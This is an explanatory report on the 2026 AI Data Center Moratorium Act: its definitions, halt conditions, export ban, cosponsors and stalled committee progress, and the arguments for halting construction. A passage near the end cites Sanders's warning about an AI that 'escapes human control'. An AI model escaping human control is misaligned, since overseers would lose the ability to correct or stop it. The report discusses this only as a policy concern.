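# Congressional support for the AI Data Center Moratorium Act and its fate in 2026

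## What the bill says and what it needs to become law

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is a bill before the United States Congress. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country until Congress passes further laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. The bill sets no end date for the moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 25 March 2026 as S. 4214, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House on 24 June as H.R. 9442.

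Sanders is an independent from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats. Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that he was probably the first member of Congress to call for a national halt. Ocasio-Cortez is a Democrat from New York. PBS News described both as high-profile progressives in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). They want to stop the construction of AI data centers. A data center is an industrial building that houses computer servers, storage drives and network equipment, mostly in tall frames called racks. In an AI data center, many of the servers hold graphics processors (GPUs), chips that companies use to train AI models and then run them for customers. GPUs draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so these sites need large electrical connections and heavy cooling.

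### Which sites count

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has four sections: a title, findings, the moratorium, and export controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same wording, so the two are companion bills.

The definition of an AI data center in section 3(a) begins with buildings, equipment, structures and other stationary items such as server racks. These count as one site if they stand on the same or connected land and one company, or a group of companies under common control, owns or operates them. Splitting a campus into several small buildings or renting the space to many tenants would not get a developer or landlord around a size limit.

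Such a site is an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first is that people develop or operate AI models there "at scale," with no minimum size. The second is that the site has a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or has a cooling system that brings liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware in it. The second test applies regardless of what the machines are used for.

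Twenty megawatts would supply roughly 16,000 American homes, by the conversion in *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a report from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The 20-megawatt limit appears to cover the whole site, including cooling. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the average site draws 1.52 times as much power as its computing equipment alone, so about 13 megawatts of computers would reach the limit. The Congressional Research Service also cites a measurement of one eight-GPU machine that drew about 7.9 kilowatts while training a model, so three of these machines in one rack would exceed the 20-kilowatt threshold.

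Suppose a company runs a chatbot for millions of people from a 12-megawatt building with air-cooled racks of 15 kilowatts each. The site meets no part of the power test, but it still meets the use test, because running a model for that many people is operation at scale on any ordinary reading.

A bank might have a 30-megawatt site that handles payments and account records and does no AI work. If nearly all its racks draw 8 kilowatts but one row is wired for 25, the power test still covers the whole site. Sites like this may not be rare. In *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), a report by the Uptime Institute, an industry body that certifies data centers, 24% of operators put their site's computing capacity at 30 megawatts or more, and 39% had at least one rack at 20 kilowatts or above. Donnellan and colleagues found that ordinary business software drives the densest racks at 59% of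 sites, compared with 21% for training generative AI. These figures are worldwide, and only about a quarter of respondents were in the United States and Canada. The figures also do not show how many sites are both large and dense, but they suggest that the power test would reach well beyond AI companies.

A third site meets neither test. It draws 25 megawatts, stores backups and photographs, does no AI work, and has air-cooled racks that can take at most 12 kilowatts each. It could cool the room's air with chilled water without changing this, since the text covers only liquid that reaches the hardware. Racks with such low power are still normal. At 69% of the sites in the Uptime Institute's survey, the most common rack is under 10 kilowatts.

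The definition's weak point is the phrase "at scale," which the bill does not tie to any number of users, chips or calculations. The definition might or might not cover a university that trains small models on a few dozen GPUs, or a hospital that runs a model to read scans. Readers have often missed the use test. The law firm Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), for example, described the halt as covering sites of 20 megawatts or more, which leaves out every smaller site that does AI work.

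Part of the confusion comes from *Section by Section* (2026), a summary that the sponsors published alongside the bill and that is less precise than the legal text. For instance, it describes a halt on "new" projects, but the bill covers both new and existing sites. On the day of the announcement, the Washington Examiner article *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted two sentences of the summary as the bill's text.

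### The halt and the conditions for lifting it

The bill would bar the construction or upgrading of AI data centers from the day it became law, saying that such work may not "commence or proceed." Troutman's lawyers advised clients to consider whether a moratorium would stop projects already in progress. On a plain reading, the word "proceed" means this one would, and the bill makes no exception for half-finished buildings, signed contracts or permits already granted. Legislators often argue over such exceptions. Troutman gives the example of Oldham County, Kentucky, where officials dropped a clause from their moratorium that would have spared applications already filed, and a developer then gave up a 100-megawatt project.

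Existing AI data centers could keep operating but could not upgrade, a term the bill also leaves undefined. Adding a new hall is surely an upgrade. Replacing old servers with faster ones may be one too, since the definition of the site includes the server racks. A third of the operators in the Uptime Institute's survey replace their servers every three years or sooner, so if replacement counts as an upgrade, the moratorium would soon affect many working sites. If it does not, companies could keep adding computing power inside their existing buildings.

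State pauses have been narrower. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, another Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), says that New York's governor paused state environmental permits for large data centers for up to one year in July 2026, and that the governor of Texas ordered a pause in August until an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid is complete. The Texas order has no fixed end date, but state officials can finish the audit on their own, while the federal halt would end only if Congress passed another law.

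Section 3(b) lists what that legislation must ensure:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they work safely and pose no threat to working families' health and well-being, to privacy, to civil rights or to "the future of humanity."
- Policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers.
- The American people share in the wealth that Big Tech companies generate.
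- An AI data center does not raise consumers' utility or electricity bills. (Later debates call these consumers ratepayers: the households and businesses that pay for electricity.)
- It does not worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities it would affect have the power to approve or reject it.
- No government subsidizes its construction, upgrading or operation.
- It creates union jobs, with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions that set the terms of work for a whole project.

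The five conditions on data centers themselves, from electricity bills onward, would apply to sites that companies build or upgrade after the halt ends.

Some of these conditions would be easier to write precisely into law than others. Approval before release has a model in federal law, which already requires new medicines to be safe and effective, and statutes commonly cover labor standards and subsidies. But a requirement to "prevent" job displacement, rather than reduce it or compensate for it, has no obvious limit, and a strict reader could argue that any site running on natural gas worsens the threat of climate change. Thompson and Richesin (2026), in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*, an analysis for the financial data company S&P Global, called the bill's plan vague and suspected theatrics. The criticism of vagueness is fair for several of the conditions but weaker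 for the halt, which is straightforward.

Under the bill, the moratorium would stay in force even after new laws met all eight conditions, unless one of those laws expressly terminated it. The bill names no official or court to judge whether the new laws "ensure" what they should, so in practice Congress would make that judgment when it wrote the termination provision. The conditions could not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary law without meeting them. The list is better understood as the sponsors' statement of what they want in exchange for letting construction resume. Either way of ending the moratorium would take a second act of Congress, and whatever made the first hard to pass would probably make the second hard too.

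The bill's enforcement provisions are weak. It sets no fines, but it lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. If a company kept building, federal lawyers would presumably have to ask a court to stop it. The permit power may also be limited, because states and localities have traditionally regulated data centers and Congress cannot order state officials to act on its behalf. A September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, summarized by the website Legis1, describes that constitutional limit. It also identifies the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states, as a basis for regulating data center construction directly. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as part of interstate commerce, but no court has yet ruled on data centers specifically.

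### Public reports on every site

Section 3(c) would take effect at once and has no end date, so it would outlast the halt. Every quarter the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a report on AI data centers and publish it online. For each site the report must cover:

- financial vehicles, and any agreements over land, utilities or with government bodies
- energy use and infrastructure needs
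- water use, wastewater, heat output and cooling chemicals
- greenhouse gas emissions, with air quality readings from the edge of the site
- noise
- wages and benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs
- a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidy.

Much of this information is not public today. Lawson and colleagues note that nobody has comprehensive statistics on how much power data centers consume. Nine of 50 facilities replied to a federal pilot survey, according to a 2021 report described by the Congressional Research Service. A reporting requirement backed by subpoenas would make this information public even if every other part of the bill failed. Thompson and Richesin concluded that it would essentially end AI data center operators' use of nondisclosure agreements.

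The ban on subsidies is a condition for future sites, but the subsidy certificate covers every AI data center, including those already running. Troutman counted 38 states that offer tax incentives for data centers. Many existing operators could not truthfully certify that they had received no subsidies, and the bill does not specify what would happen to them.

### The export ban

Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws comparable to those on the list of conditions, if the hardware is for use in AI data centers or for training or deploying AI models at scale. The prohibition would also cover reexport (shipment from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country.

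The sponsors' summary refers to advanced AI chips, but the legal definition covers all semiconductors, integrated circuits and products that contain them, including computers, network equipment and storage systems. The intended use narrows the ban. Office laptops shipped to Germany would be unaffected, while ordinary network switches shipped to a German AI data center would be banned.

The ban has no exemption for allies, and on the first day it would probably apply to every country. To qualify, a government would need something comparable to the whole package, including approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, shared wealth and local consent. The United States would not have those laws yet, so Commerce Department officials would be comparing foreign laws with American ones that Congress had still to write. A smaller drafting problem is that the definition of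 an AI data center applies only "in this section," meaning section 3, but section 4 also uses the term without defining it.

The sponsors argue that the ban is needed because a halt in one country could just move the work elsewhere. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet." Whether it would do that or would hand the market to China is covered with the arguments against the bill. Under the bill's text, a law ending the moratorium would leave the ban, in section 4, in force unless Congress repealed that too.

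### The findings

The bill opens with findings that include quotations, most of them from people whose companies it would restrain. The findings impose no duties, but they show how the sponsors justify the rest of the bill. Some of the quotations warn about AI's effects. Elon Musk predicts that AI and robots will replace all jobs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI that most white-collar work will be automated within 18 months. The findings also quote people outside the AI companies. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, expects AI to eliminate half of white-collar jobs, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

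The other group is calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 open letter calling for AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. These support the bill less directly than the sponsors suggest, because none of the quoted statements includes a call to halt construction. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would favor slowing down or pausing if others did the same, but the bill's halt would begin even if no other country joined.

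Only one of the bill's findings concerns electricity. It describes Mark Zuckerberg's data center in Louisiana as the size of Manhattan, with three times the electricity use of New Orleans. The justification is therefore mostly about jobs and safety, even though the conditions cover power bills and local consent at length. By June the public emphasis had moved a little further from catastrophe. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, has "long-term economic and social stability" where Sanders's announcement had "the future of humanity." The House bill kept the original phrase.

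### From introduction to law

Any member can introduce a bill, and other members can sign on as cosponsors. A cosponsor formally supports the bill but can still vote against it. Nine House Democrats cosponsored H.R. 9442 on the day it was introduced.

The bill is next referred to the committee or committees that may consider it. S. 4214 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record, H.R. 9442 went to Energy and Commerce, and also to Foreign Affairs for a period that the Speaker would decide, with each committee considering only the provisions in its jurisdiction. Foreign Affairs was presumably included because of the export ban.

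Most bills stop in committee. PolicySoup's page tracking S. 4214, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, listed the bill as in committee in August 2026, the second of five stages (introduced, committee, floor, president, law). A committee may hold a hearing, where members question witnesses, and then a markup, where they amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The chair, who comes from the majority party, largely controls whether either takes place. The ranking member, who is the most senior member of the minority, usually becomes chair if control of the chamber changes. The chair of House Energy and Commerce is Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and the ranking member is Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat. *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, from E&E News, identified Pallone as the person who would take over the committee.

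A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. For a contested bill, the usual obstacle in the Senate is the filibuster, extended debate that blocks most legislation unless 60 senators vote to end it. Companion bills give each chamber a version to start from, but both chambers must eventually pass the same bill with the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

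All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after a lame-duck session that begins once the November election is over. A bill that has not become law by the end of that session expires, however many cosponsors it has. Its supporters must then reintroduce it in the 120th Congress and start over with a new referral.

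## What happened to the two bills in 2026

Neither bill got further than being referred to committee. By the end of August, no committee had held a hearing, markup or vote on either, and coverage in November gives no sign that this had changed. The House bill went from nine cosponsors in June to 14 at the end of August. By early November, no senator had cosponsored Sanders's bill.

### Introduction and referral

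A few members of Congress wanted a national moratorium before there was a bill. In 2025 hundreds of advocacy groups, led by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, wrote to both chambers to ask for one. According to *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* (Portuondo, 2026), only Sanders appeared to take up the request. By 10 March 2026 a handful of other lawmakers also supported the idea, including Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, who said that this did not make them "anti-innovation."

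Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the act together at the Capitol on 25 March. Sanders introduced S. 4214 the same day, and his is the only name on the U.S. Senate's copy. Ocasio-Cortez did not introduce the House bill, H.R. 9442, until 24 June.

News reports often date both bills to March, and the Associated Press story from that day shows how the mistake could spread. The version PBS News carried says the two lawmakers "are introducing" a bill that has yet to be formally introduced. A later version, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), says both introduced it that Wednesday. A syndicated report on ArcaMax called the text a "draft bill," which was accurate for the House bill, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote only that the pair had "announced" it.

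Sources also disagree about the June introduction date. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) puts the introduction on a Tuesday, but 24 June was a Wednesday. Some cosponsors publicized their support only later. Office of Rep. André Carson's *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026) is dated 29 June and describes Carson as joining in the introduction "today." Terri Sewell of Alabama announced her support on 21 July. The official House text shows that both names were on the bill from its first day, so a count based on press releases would wrongly show growth in July.

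House members could not sign the bill before 24 June, so the 14 names on it at the end of August took just under ten weeks to collect. Dating the bill from March would make its support appear to have grown much more slowly.

H.R. 9442 went to the Foreign Affairs Committee as well as Energy and Commerce because House rules assign export controls to Foreign Affairs. The Senate normally sends a whole bill to the committee that covers its main subject, so S. 4214 went only to the Commerce Committee, even though the Banking Committee usually handles export controls.

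Energy and Commerce is the lead committee in the House. The export ban also lets opponents slow the bill down in Foreign Affairs, though a Speaker who wanted a vote could set that committee a deadline and then move the bill forward without it.

### The count over time

The House bill, H.R. 9442, had nine cosponsors on 24 June 2026. It had 14 on 31 August, according to LegiScan, a website that tracks legislation. All 14 were Democrats.

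The *Congressional Record*, the official account of each day's proceedings, prints the names of new House cosponsors. Members signed on to hundreds of bills from 31 August to 2 September, but the Congressional Record (2026) lists no additions to or withdrawals from H.R. 9442 on those days. The cosponsor count was therefore still 14 on 2 September.

Over the same three days, nine Republicans signed on to H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays for data centers' power. Later that month, the House passed a bill on those costs, CBS News reported in *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*.

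One secondary count puts H.R. 9442 at 20 cosponsors on 5 November. That figure is less certain than the August one, which comes with a full list of names. If it is right, six more members signed in the nine weeks after 2 September, compared with five in the ten weeks before. The pace would have changed little during an election campaign in which data centers were a major issue. The six were probably Democrats too, since Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) described the bill on 13 November as having the support of "several other Democrats" and mentioned no Republican cosponsor.

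Including Ocasio-Cortez, the August list has 15 members, or about 7 percent of House Democrats. The November figure would raise that share to about 10 percent. A majority of the full House is 218 members.

S. 4214 had no cosponsors in early November, more than seven months after its introduction. A senator can introduce a bill without first looking for cosponsors, so their absence in March is weak evidence of how much support the bill had. Their absence in November is stronger evidence that support was limited. Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who often cosponsor Sanders's bills, had not cosponsored this one. Neither had Raphael Warnock of Georgia, who called for a statewide moratorium there in August. According to Newsweek, Warnock would let a project go ahead if it did not raise water or electricity bills, pollute the air or water, make noise, or involve secret deals with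 developers. These conditions overlap a good deal with Sanders's conditions on data centers, so the obstacle for a senator like Warnock may be the bill's national scope or its demands about AI itself.

### Who signed the House bill

The table sorts the 14 cosponsors on the 31 August list by the Census Bureau's four regions.

| Region | Signed on 24 June | Added by 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | Jim McGovern (Massachusetts), Bonnie Watson Coleman (New Jersey), Dan Goldman (New York) | LaMonica McIver (New Jersey) |
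| Midwest | Rashida Tlaib (Michigan), Jesús "Chuy" García (Illinois), André Carson (Indiana) | None |
| South | Terri Sewell (Alabama), Steve Cohen (Tennessee) | Shomari Figures (Alabama), Kweisi Mfume (Maryland) |
| West | Adelita Grijalva (Arizona) | Maxine Waters (California), Mark DeSaulnier (California) |

Support is spread more widely than the sponsors' reputations would suggest. The list includes both of Alabama's House Democrats and Tennessee's only one. It includes nobody from Virginia, the country's largest data center market, or from Texas or Georgia, where companies are also building many data centers. Members from those states may hear more complaints about data centers, but they also represent more workers and local governments that earn money from them.

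The 14 were less varied politically, since almost all came from districts that Democrats had been winning easily. The main exception is Figures, who won an Alabama seat by about nine points in 2024. Most Democrats who needed Republican votes to keep their seats did not join the 14.

Most of the cosponsors belong to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which organizes the left wing of the House Democrats, but the great majority of its nearly 100 members had not signed. Those who had not signed included its chair, Greg Casar of Texas, as well as Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Summer Lee, who are usually close to Ocasio-Cortez. Pramila Jayapal, a former chair, and Frost had not signed either. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) had named Jayapal as one of the progressives among whom the idea was gaining support.

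Membership in the Congressional Black Caucus is at least as useful for understanding the list. Seven of the 14 belong to it: Watson Coleman, Sewell, Carson, McIver, Waters, Figures and Mfume. They include four of the five who joined after the introduction, and Waters and Mfume are former chairs of the caucus. Sewell also belongs to the more business-friendly New Democrat Coalition and is hard to place in the party's left wing.

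Sewell's and Carson's statements emphasize local burdens more than the bill's findings do. Office of Rep. Terri Sewell's *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026) begins with the centers' "enormous demands for water and other public resources" and the concern these have caused in Sewell's district. Carson spoke of families already facing high prices for groceries, gas and housing. Carson also said that data centers could create good union jobs as well as eliminate jobs. That argument supports attaching conditions to construction and only indirectly supports stopping it.

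The cosponsors include long-serving members as well as newcomers. Waters has served since 1991 and McGovern since 1997, while Grijalva took office in November 2025. Waters is the ranking member of the Financial Services Committee and McGovern of the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major bills on the House floor. Either could help a bill that was already advancing, but neither committee had received this one.

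The bill had very little support on the committees that had received it. Ocasio-Cortez sits on Energy and Commerce, but none of the 14 cosponsors did, according to assignments at the start of the 119th Congress, and only one, Mfume, sat on Foreign Affairs. In the Senate, Sanders is not on the Commerce Committee, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, one of its Democrats, rejected the moratorium on the day of the announcement.

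The most important name missing from the August list is Frank Pallone, the ranking member of Energy and Commerce. He endorsed a national moratorium on 24 June, the day the bill was introduced in the House, but had not cosponsored it by 2 September. His office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes him as wanting a halt until there is a way to protect "air, water, and power bills." The quote doesn't mention the bill's other aims, such as approving AI products, sharing wealth or restricting exports. Members can support a halt without supporting this text, so cosponsor counts understate support for the idea, and a public endorsement of a moratorium is not a promise to vote for H.R. 9442.

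Similarly, Chellie Pingree of Maine was not a cosponsor at the start of September but appeared on 17 November with members urging Congress to pass the bill. She may have signed on as a cosponsor in between.

No Republican had signed on as a cosponsor by 2 September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a moratorium in November and could have cosponsored S. 4214 if he found its terms acceptable. Newsweek named Sanders as a possible ally of Hawley but described no agreement between them on a bill.

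### What the committees did

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the moratorium bill, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. The same day, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a markup of other bills about data centers and the electric grid, where Pallone endorsed a halt.

A week later the full committee was preparing to vote on data center energy bills. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported that a moratorium "is not on the table" and that Pallone's endorsement had drawn little support from colleagues. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that he had not discussed it with Pallone or taken that position himself.

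The committee had time to consider data centers, and its Republican majority, under Brett Guthrie, chose to take up bills that let construction continue. The Senate Commerce Committee had the same choice. Its chair, Ted Cruz, is a Texas Republican who has argued for light regulation of AI.

On 7 August, PolicySoup listed no hearings, committee meetings, committee reports or amendments for the Senate bill, S. 4214. As of 31 August, LegiScan still listed the March referral as the only action on that bill. Its page on the House bill, H.R. 9442, listed nothing after 24 June. That page also gives the bill "25% progression," which is the figure LegiScan gives any bill that has been introduced but has not passed either chamber, not an estimate of its chances.

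Members can also offer the text of a stalled bill as an amendment to another one. PolicySoup's count of zero amendments covers only those to S. 4214 itself, so it does not show whether anyone tried this. The most likely occasions were the summer markups in Energy and Commerce and the House's September debate on energy costs. There is no report of anyone forcing a vote on the moratorium at either. The moratorium would probably have lost, but a vote would have put every member present on record, including the many Democrats who had avoided taking a position.

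The Congressional Research Service has published background reports on data centers. PolicySoup links S. 4214 to one of them, by Peter Folger, Elena Humphreys and Nicole Carter, on the growth of data centers and concerns about the resources they need. A September report on Congress's constitutional power to regulate data centers would matter more if a committee took up the bill. Neither report is a step in the legislative process, because the service writes for all of Congress and does not recommend how to vote.

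By late June, Sanders had introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which corresponds to one of the conditions for lifting the moratorium, that Americans share in the wealth from AI. Under the bill, as Broadband Breakfast described it, a federal fund would hold stakes in the major AI companies. Sanders put the fund's value at about $7 trillion, with a first dividend of $1,000 for every American.

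### The forecasts of March

Reporters expected this outcome from the start. The Associated Press wrote on 25 March that the bill was "unlikely to advance in either the House or Senate." Portuondo and Davidson made the same forecast only for "the current Congress," and ArcaMax made it only for as long as Republicans controlled Congress. In June, Broadband Breakfast gave the bill "long odds," citing the Trump administration's wish to speed up AI development and construction.

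The forecasts held, but they were easy to make. House bill numbers, which are assigned in order, had exceeded 10,200 in the 119th Congress by 2 September. Only a few percent of bills become law in a typical Congress, so a forecaster who called every bill "unlikely to advance" would nearly always be right.

Republican control of Congress explains why no committee took up the bill. The White House also favored the opposite approach. A week before the announcement, it had asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome and, as ArcaMax reported, to make data center permits easier to get.

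But a Republican chair cannot stop a Democrat from cosponsoring a bill. No Democratic senator cosponsored the Senate bill, and fewer than one in ten House Democrats had cosponsored the House bill at the end of August. This is better explained by what the Associated Press reported in March, that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium, than by Republican control alone.

The March reports did not predict support from senior members with power over energy policy or the House's agenda. Pallone's endorsement surprised even reporters who covered the committee. On 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, McGovern called for a nationwide moratorium at a Food & Water Watch event outside the Capitol. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) reported that Pingree, who is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the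 Interior Department, joined the call. So did two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. Neither will be able to cosponsor H.R. 9442, because it expires when the new Congress begins and they take their seats.

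## The case for halting construction first

The moratorium's backers want construction to stop before Congress writes rules for data centers, while many other members who want rules would let companies keep building in the meantime. The backers argue that a halt would allow time to understand AI's risks, give Congress and the companies a reason to get legislation passed, and immediately protect communities from higher bills and pollution. Speeches for the bill usually combine these arguments, but they rest on different evidence, and the bill serves some of these aims better than others.

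### Buying time

Sanders mainly argues that AI is moving too fast for Congress to keep up. In March he said that Congress was "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI, and his office described the bill as a way to slow the technology and "give democracy a chance to catch up." He told the Washington Post that he had targeted data centers because blocking new ones would slow AI's progress and give Congress time to debate the rules, according to *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story.

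Companies make stronger models partly by training them on more chips, which need data centers to run in. Outsiders can't easily observe a training run, but a building site is hard to hide, so halting construction is a practical way to slow AI development. The bill would also stop half-finished projects, so the supply of new computing power could start to flatten within months, at least if replacing old servers counts as an upgrade.

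Under a construction moratorium, companies could still train more powerful models in the data centers they already have, and release them without federal review until Congress passed further laws. Sanders seems to accept that a construction halt is not enough. In *What's Next After the Midterms*, Sanders (2026) asked Democrats for a moratorium on AI data centers, a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but his bill contains only the moratorium. The worst danger he describes, an AI that "escapes human control," could arise in a data center that is already running.

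The bill also does little to help Congress use the pause. It sets up no commission, funds no research on AI and gives Congress no deadline. The Energy Department's quarterly reports would mostly cover the data center sites, so after a year members would know little more about whether AI models were safe.

Some of the executives quoted in the findings called for a slowdown in autumn 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But Amodei opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Amodei, proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This plan would govern how companies use their computers, while the bill would stop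 them from adding more. The two are closest on government review of AI systems, which is one of the bill's conditions for ending the halt. The sponsors can therefore fairly cite these executives on the danger and the need for oversight, but not in support of a halt to construction.

Ocasio-Cortez put less weight on future systems. She listed harms that had already happened: immigration agents working with AI companies to surveil Americans, people using AI to make sexual deepfakes of women and children, and data centers driving up electric bills. She attributed all of it to "the absence of federal legislation to regulate AI." Her office reissued the statement nearly word for word when she introduced the House bill in June.

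Of her examples, only the electric bills depend on new construction, since existing computers can run surveillance software and image generators. The Take It Down Act of 2025 had also already made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Her examples make a good case for more legislation, but they justify a halt only if it would bring that legislation about.

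### Pressure to legislate

Congressional inaction now suits the companies, because they can keep building data centers. A moratorium would leave them with idle sites and no way to expand, so firms that now resist regulation would need Congress to pass a law. Chip makers would also have reason to want a deal, because the export ban would shut them out of foreign markets.

Even if the bill never passed, the threat of a halt might lead companies that took it seriously to accept moderate rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards with $20 million from Anthropic. He told the Post in March that if the White House failed to get the limited federal rules it wanted, "plan B is Bernie at the moment."

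It is hard to tell whether companies take the bill seriously. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch pointed to the money the AI industry was putting into the 2026 elections and said, "They are aware that the momentum is against them." But the industry's committees were also campaigning against candidates who wanted strict regulation of AI without a halt, so their spending is weak evidence that they feared this bill in particular. In E&E News' *Lawmakers oppose greens’ call for data center moratorium*, Jones hoped only that the campaign would "broaden that conversation in Congress."

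If the halt did become law, its design would help the sponsors. It has no end date, so companies could not wait for it to run out, and no single official could lift it.

Companies have little reason to bargain over a halt that they expect to end by itself. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat running against Republican governor Greg Abbott, called the state's pause on data centers "a scam" that Abbott would probably drop right after the November vote. Hinojosa won, and Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, reported on 27 November that Abbott had lifted the pause. Hinojosa had promised a moratorium that would last until the state legislature could meet and pass "real protections," the same sequence as in the Sanders bill.

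The design is less helpful once the halt is in force, because the burden would fall on companies but only Congress could end it. The bill would stop a project even if its developer built its own power plant, took no subsidies, hired union labor and won a local vote, so the most useful thing the developer could do would be to lobby. Raphael Warnock's proposal for Georgia would let such a project go ahead if it also met his tests on water, pollution, noise and secrecy, which would give each developer a reason to improve its plans.

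Companies would presumably lobby for the easiest way to end the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal it, and the more conditions there are for lifting it, the more attractive repeal becomes. The sponsors' *Section by Section* leaves room for more conditions, because it describes the required legislation as including these items but "not limited to" them. Those words are not in the bill itself, where the list is mostly closed.

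Some members would also be content with deadlock, because they want no more data centers at all and construction would stay halted until Congress agreed. Forty-one senators could prolong the deadlock with a filibuster. This would give the sponsors more leverage to hold out for everything on the list, but it would also make a compromise harder to pass.

Congress has tried to force itself to act before. The Budget Control Act of 2011 scheduled automatic spending cuts that leaders of both parties disliked, in the hope that the prospect would produce a budget deal. The committee negotiating the deal failed to reach one, and the cuts began in 2013. The moratorium would create a weaker incentive to negotiate, since some members would prefer a continued halt on construction to any deal.

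A Congress with the votes to stop AI construction nationwide could probably also pass several of the conditions directly, without the halt. Backers can answer that a halt is short and easy to write, and that it can unite members who disagree about what should follow. That seems right, but those members would face the same disagreement when they wrote the law to end the halt. The argument from pressure is more convincing about what a credible threat of a halt might achieve than about what Congress would do after passing the bill.

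### Protecting communities now

Food & Water Watch argues mainly from local harm. It called for a national moratorium in October 2025, when Jones says people mostly dismissed the idea "out of hand." In December more than 230 organizations signed its letter to Congress, according to the group's *Maine Poised to Enact First State AI Data Center Moratorium*. In a March report, the group argued for a national halt to new "hyperscale" AI data centers, the very large sites that the biggest technology companies use. The bill is broader because its use test has no minimum size.

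Food & Water Watch now asks supporters to send their members of Congress a form letter, *Congress*, in favor of both bills. The letter says data centers strain water supplies, raise energy bills, worsen climate change and disrupt communities. It warns that their energy demand could triple by 2028 without regulation, and that AI in the United States could use as much electricity as 28 million households and more water than 18.5 million households. The Democratic Coalition, a political group, runs a similar campaign, *Tell Congress*.

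Food & Water Watch cites no source for these figures in the letter. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that data centers' electricity use would double or triple between 2023 and 2028, so tripling is the top of its range. By the Congressional Research Service's conversion, 28 million homes would need about 35 gigawatts, as much as 1,750 sites that each just reach the bill's 20-megawatt limit. The amounts are large but not absurd. However, much of the growth to 2028 will come from sites that were already running by late 2026, which a moratorium would not affect.

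A halt would hold down electricity bills by letting utilities put off some spending on new power plants and lines. Utilities generally recover those costs from all their customers, so a building boom can raise bills for households far from any data center. The relief would be uneven because some utilities have already built equipment for projects that the Act would stop halfway. Their other customers might have to pay for that equipment without the data centers' help.

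Backers have a stronger argument about permanence. A data center can operate for decades, and any finished before the halt would be exempt from the bill's five conditions on data centers unless its owner later upgraded it. If construction continues while Congress spends two years writing such rules, the sites finished in those years will be exempt too. That is a reason to halt construction first, regardless of one's views on superintelligence or how Congress would bargain.

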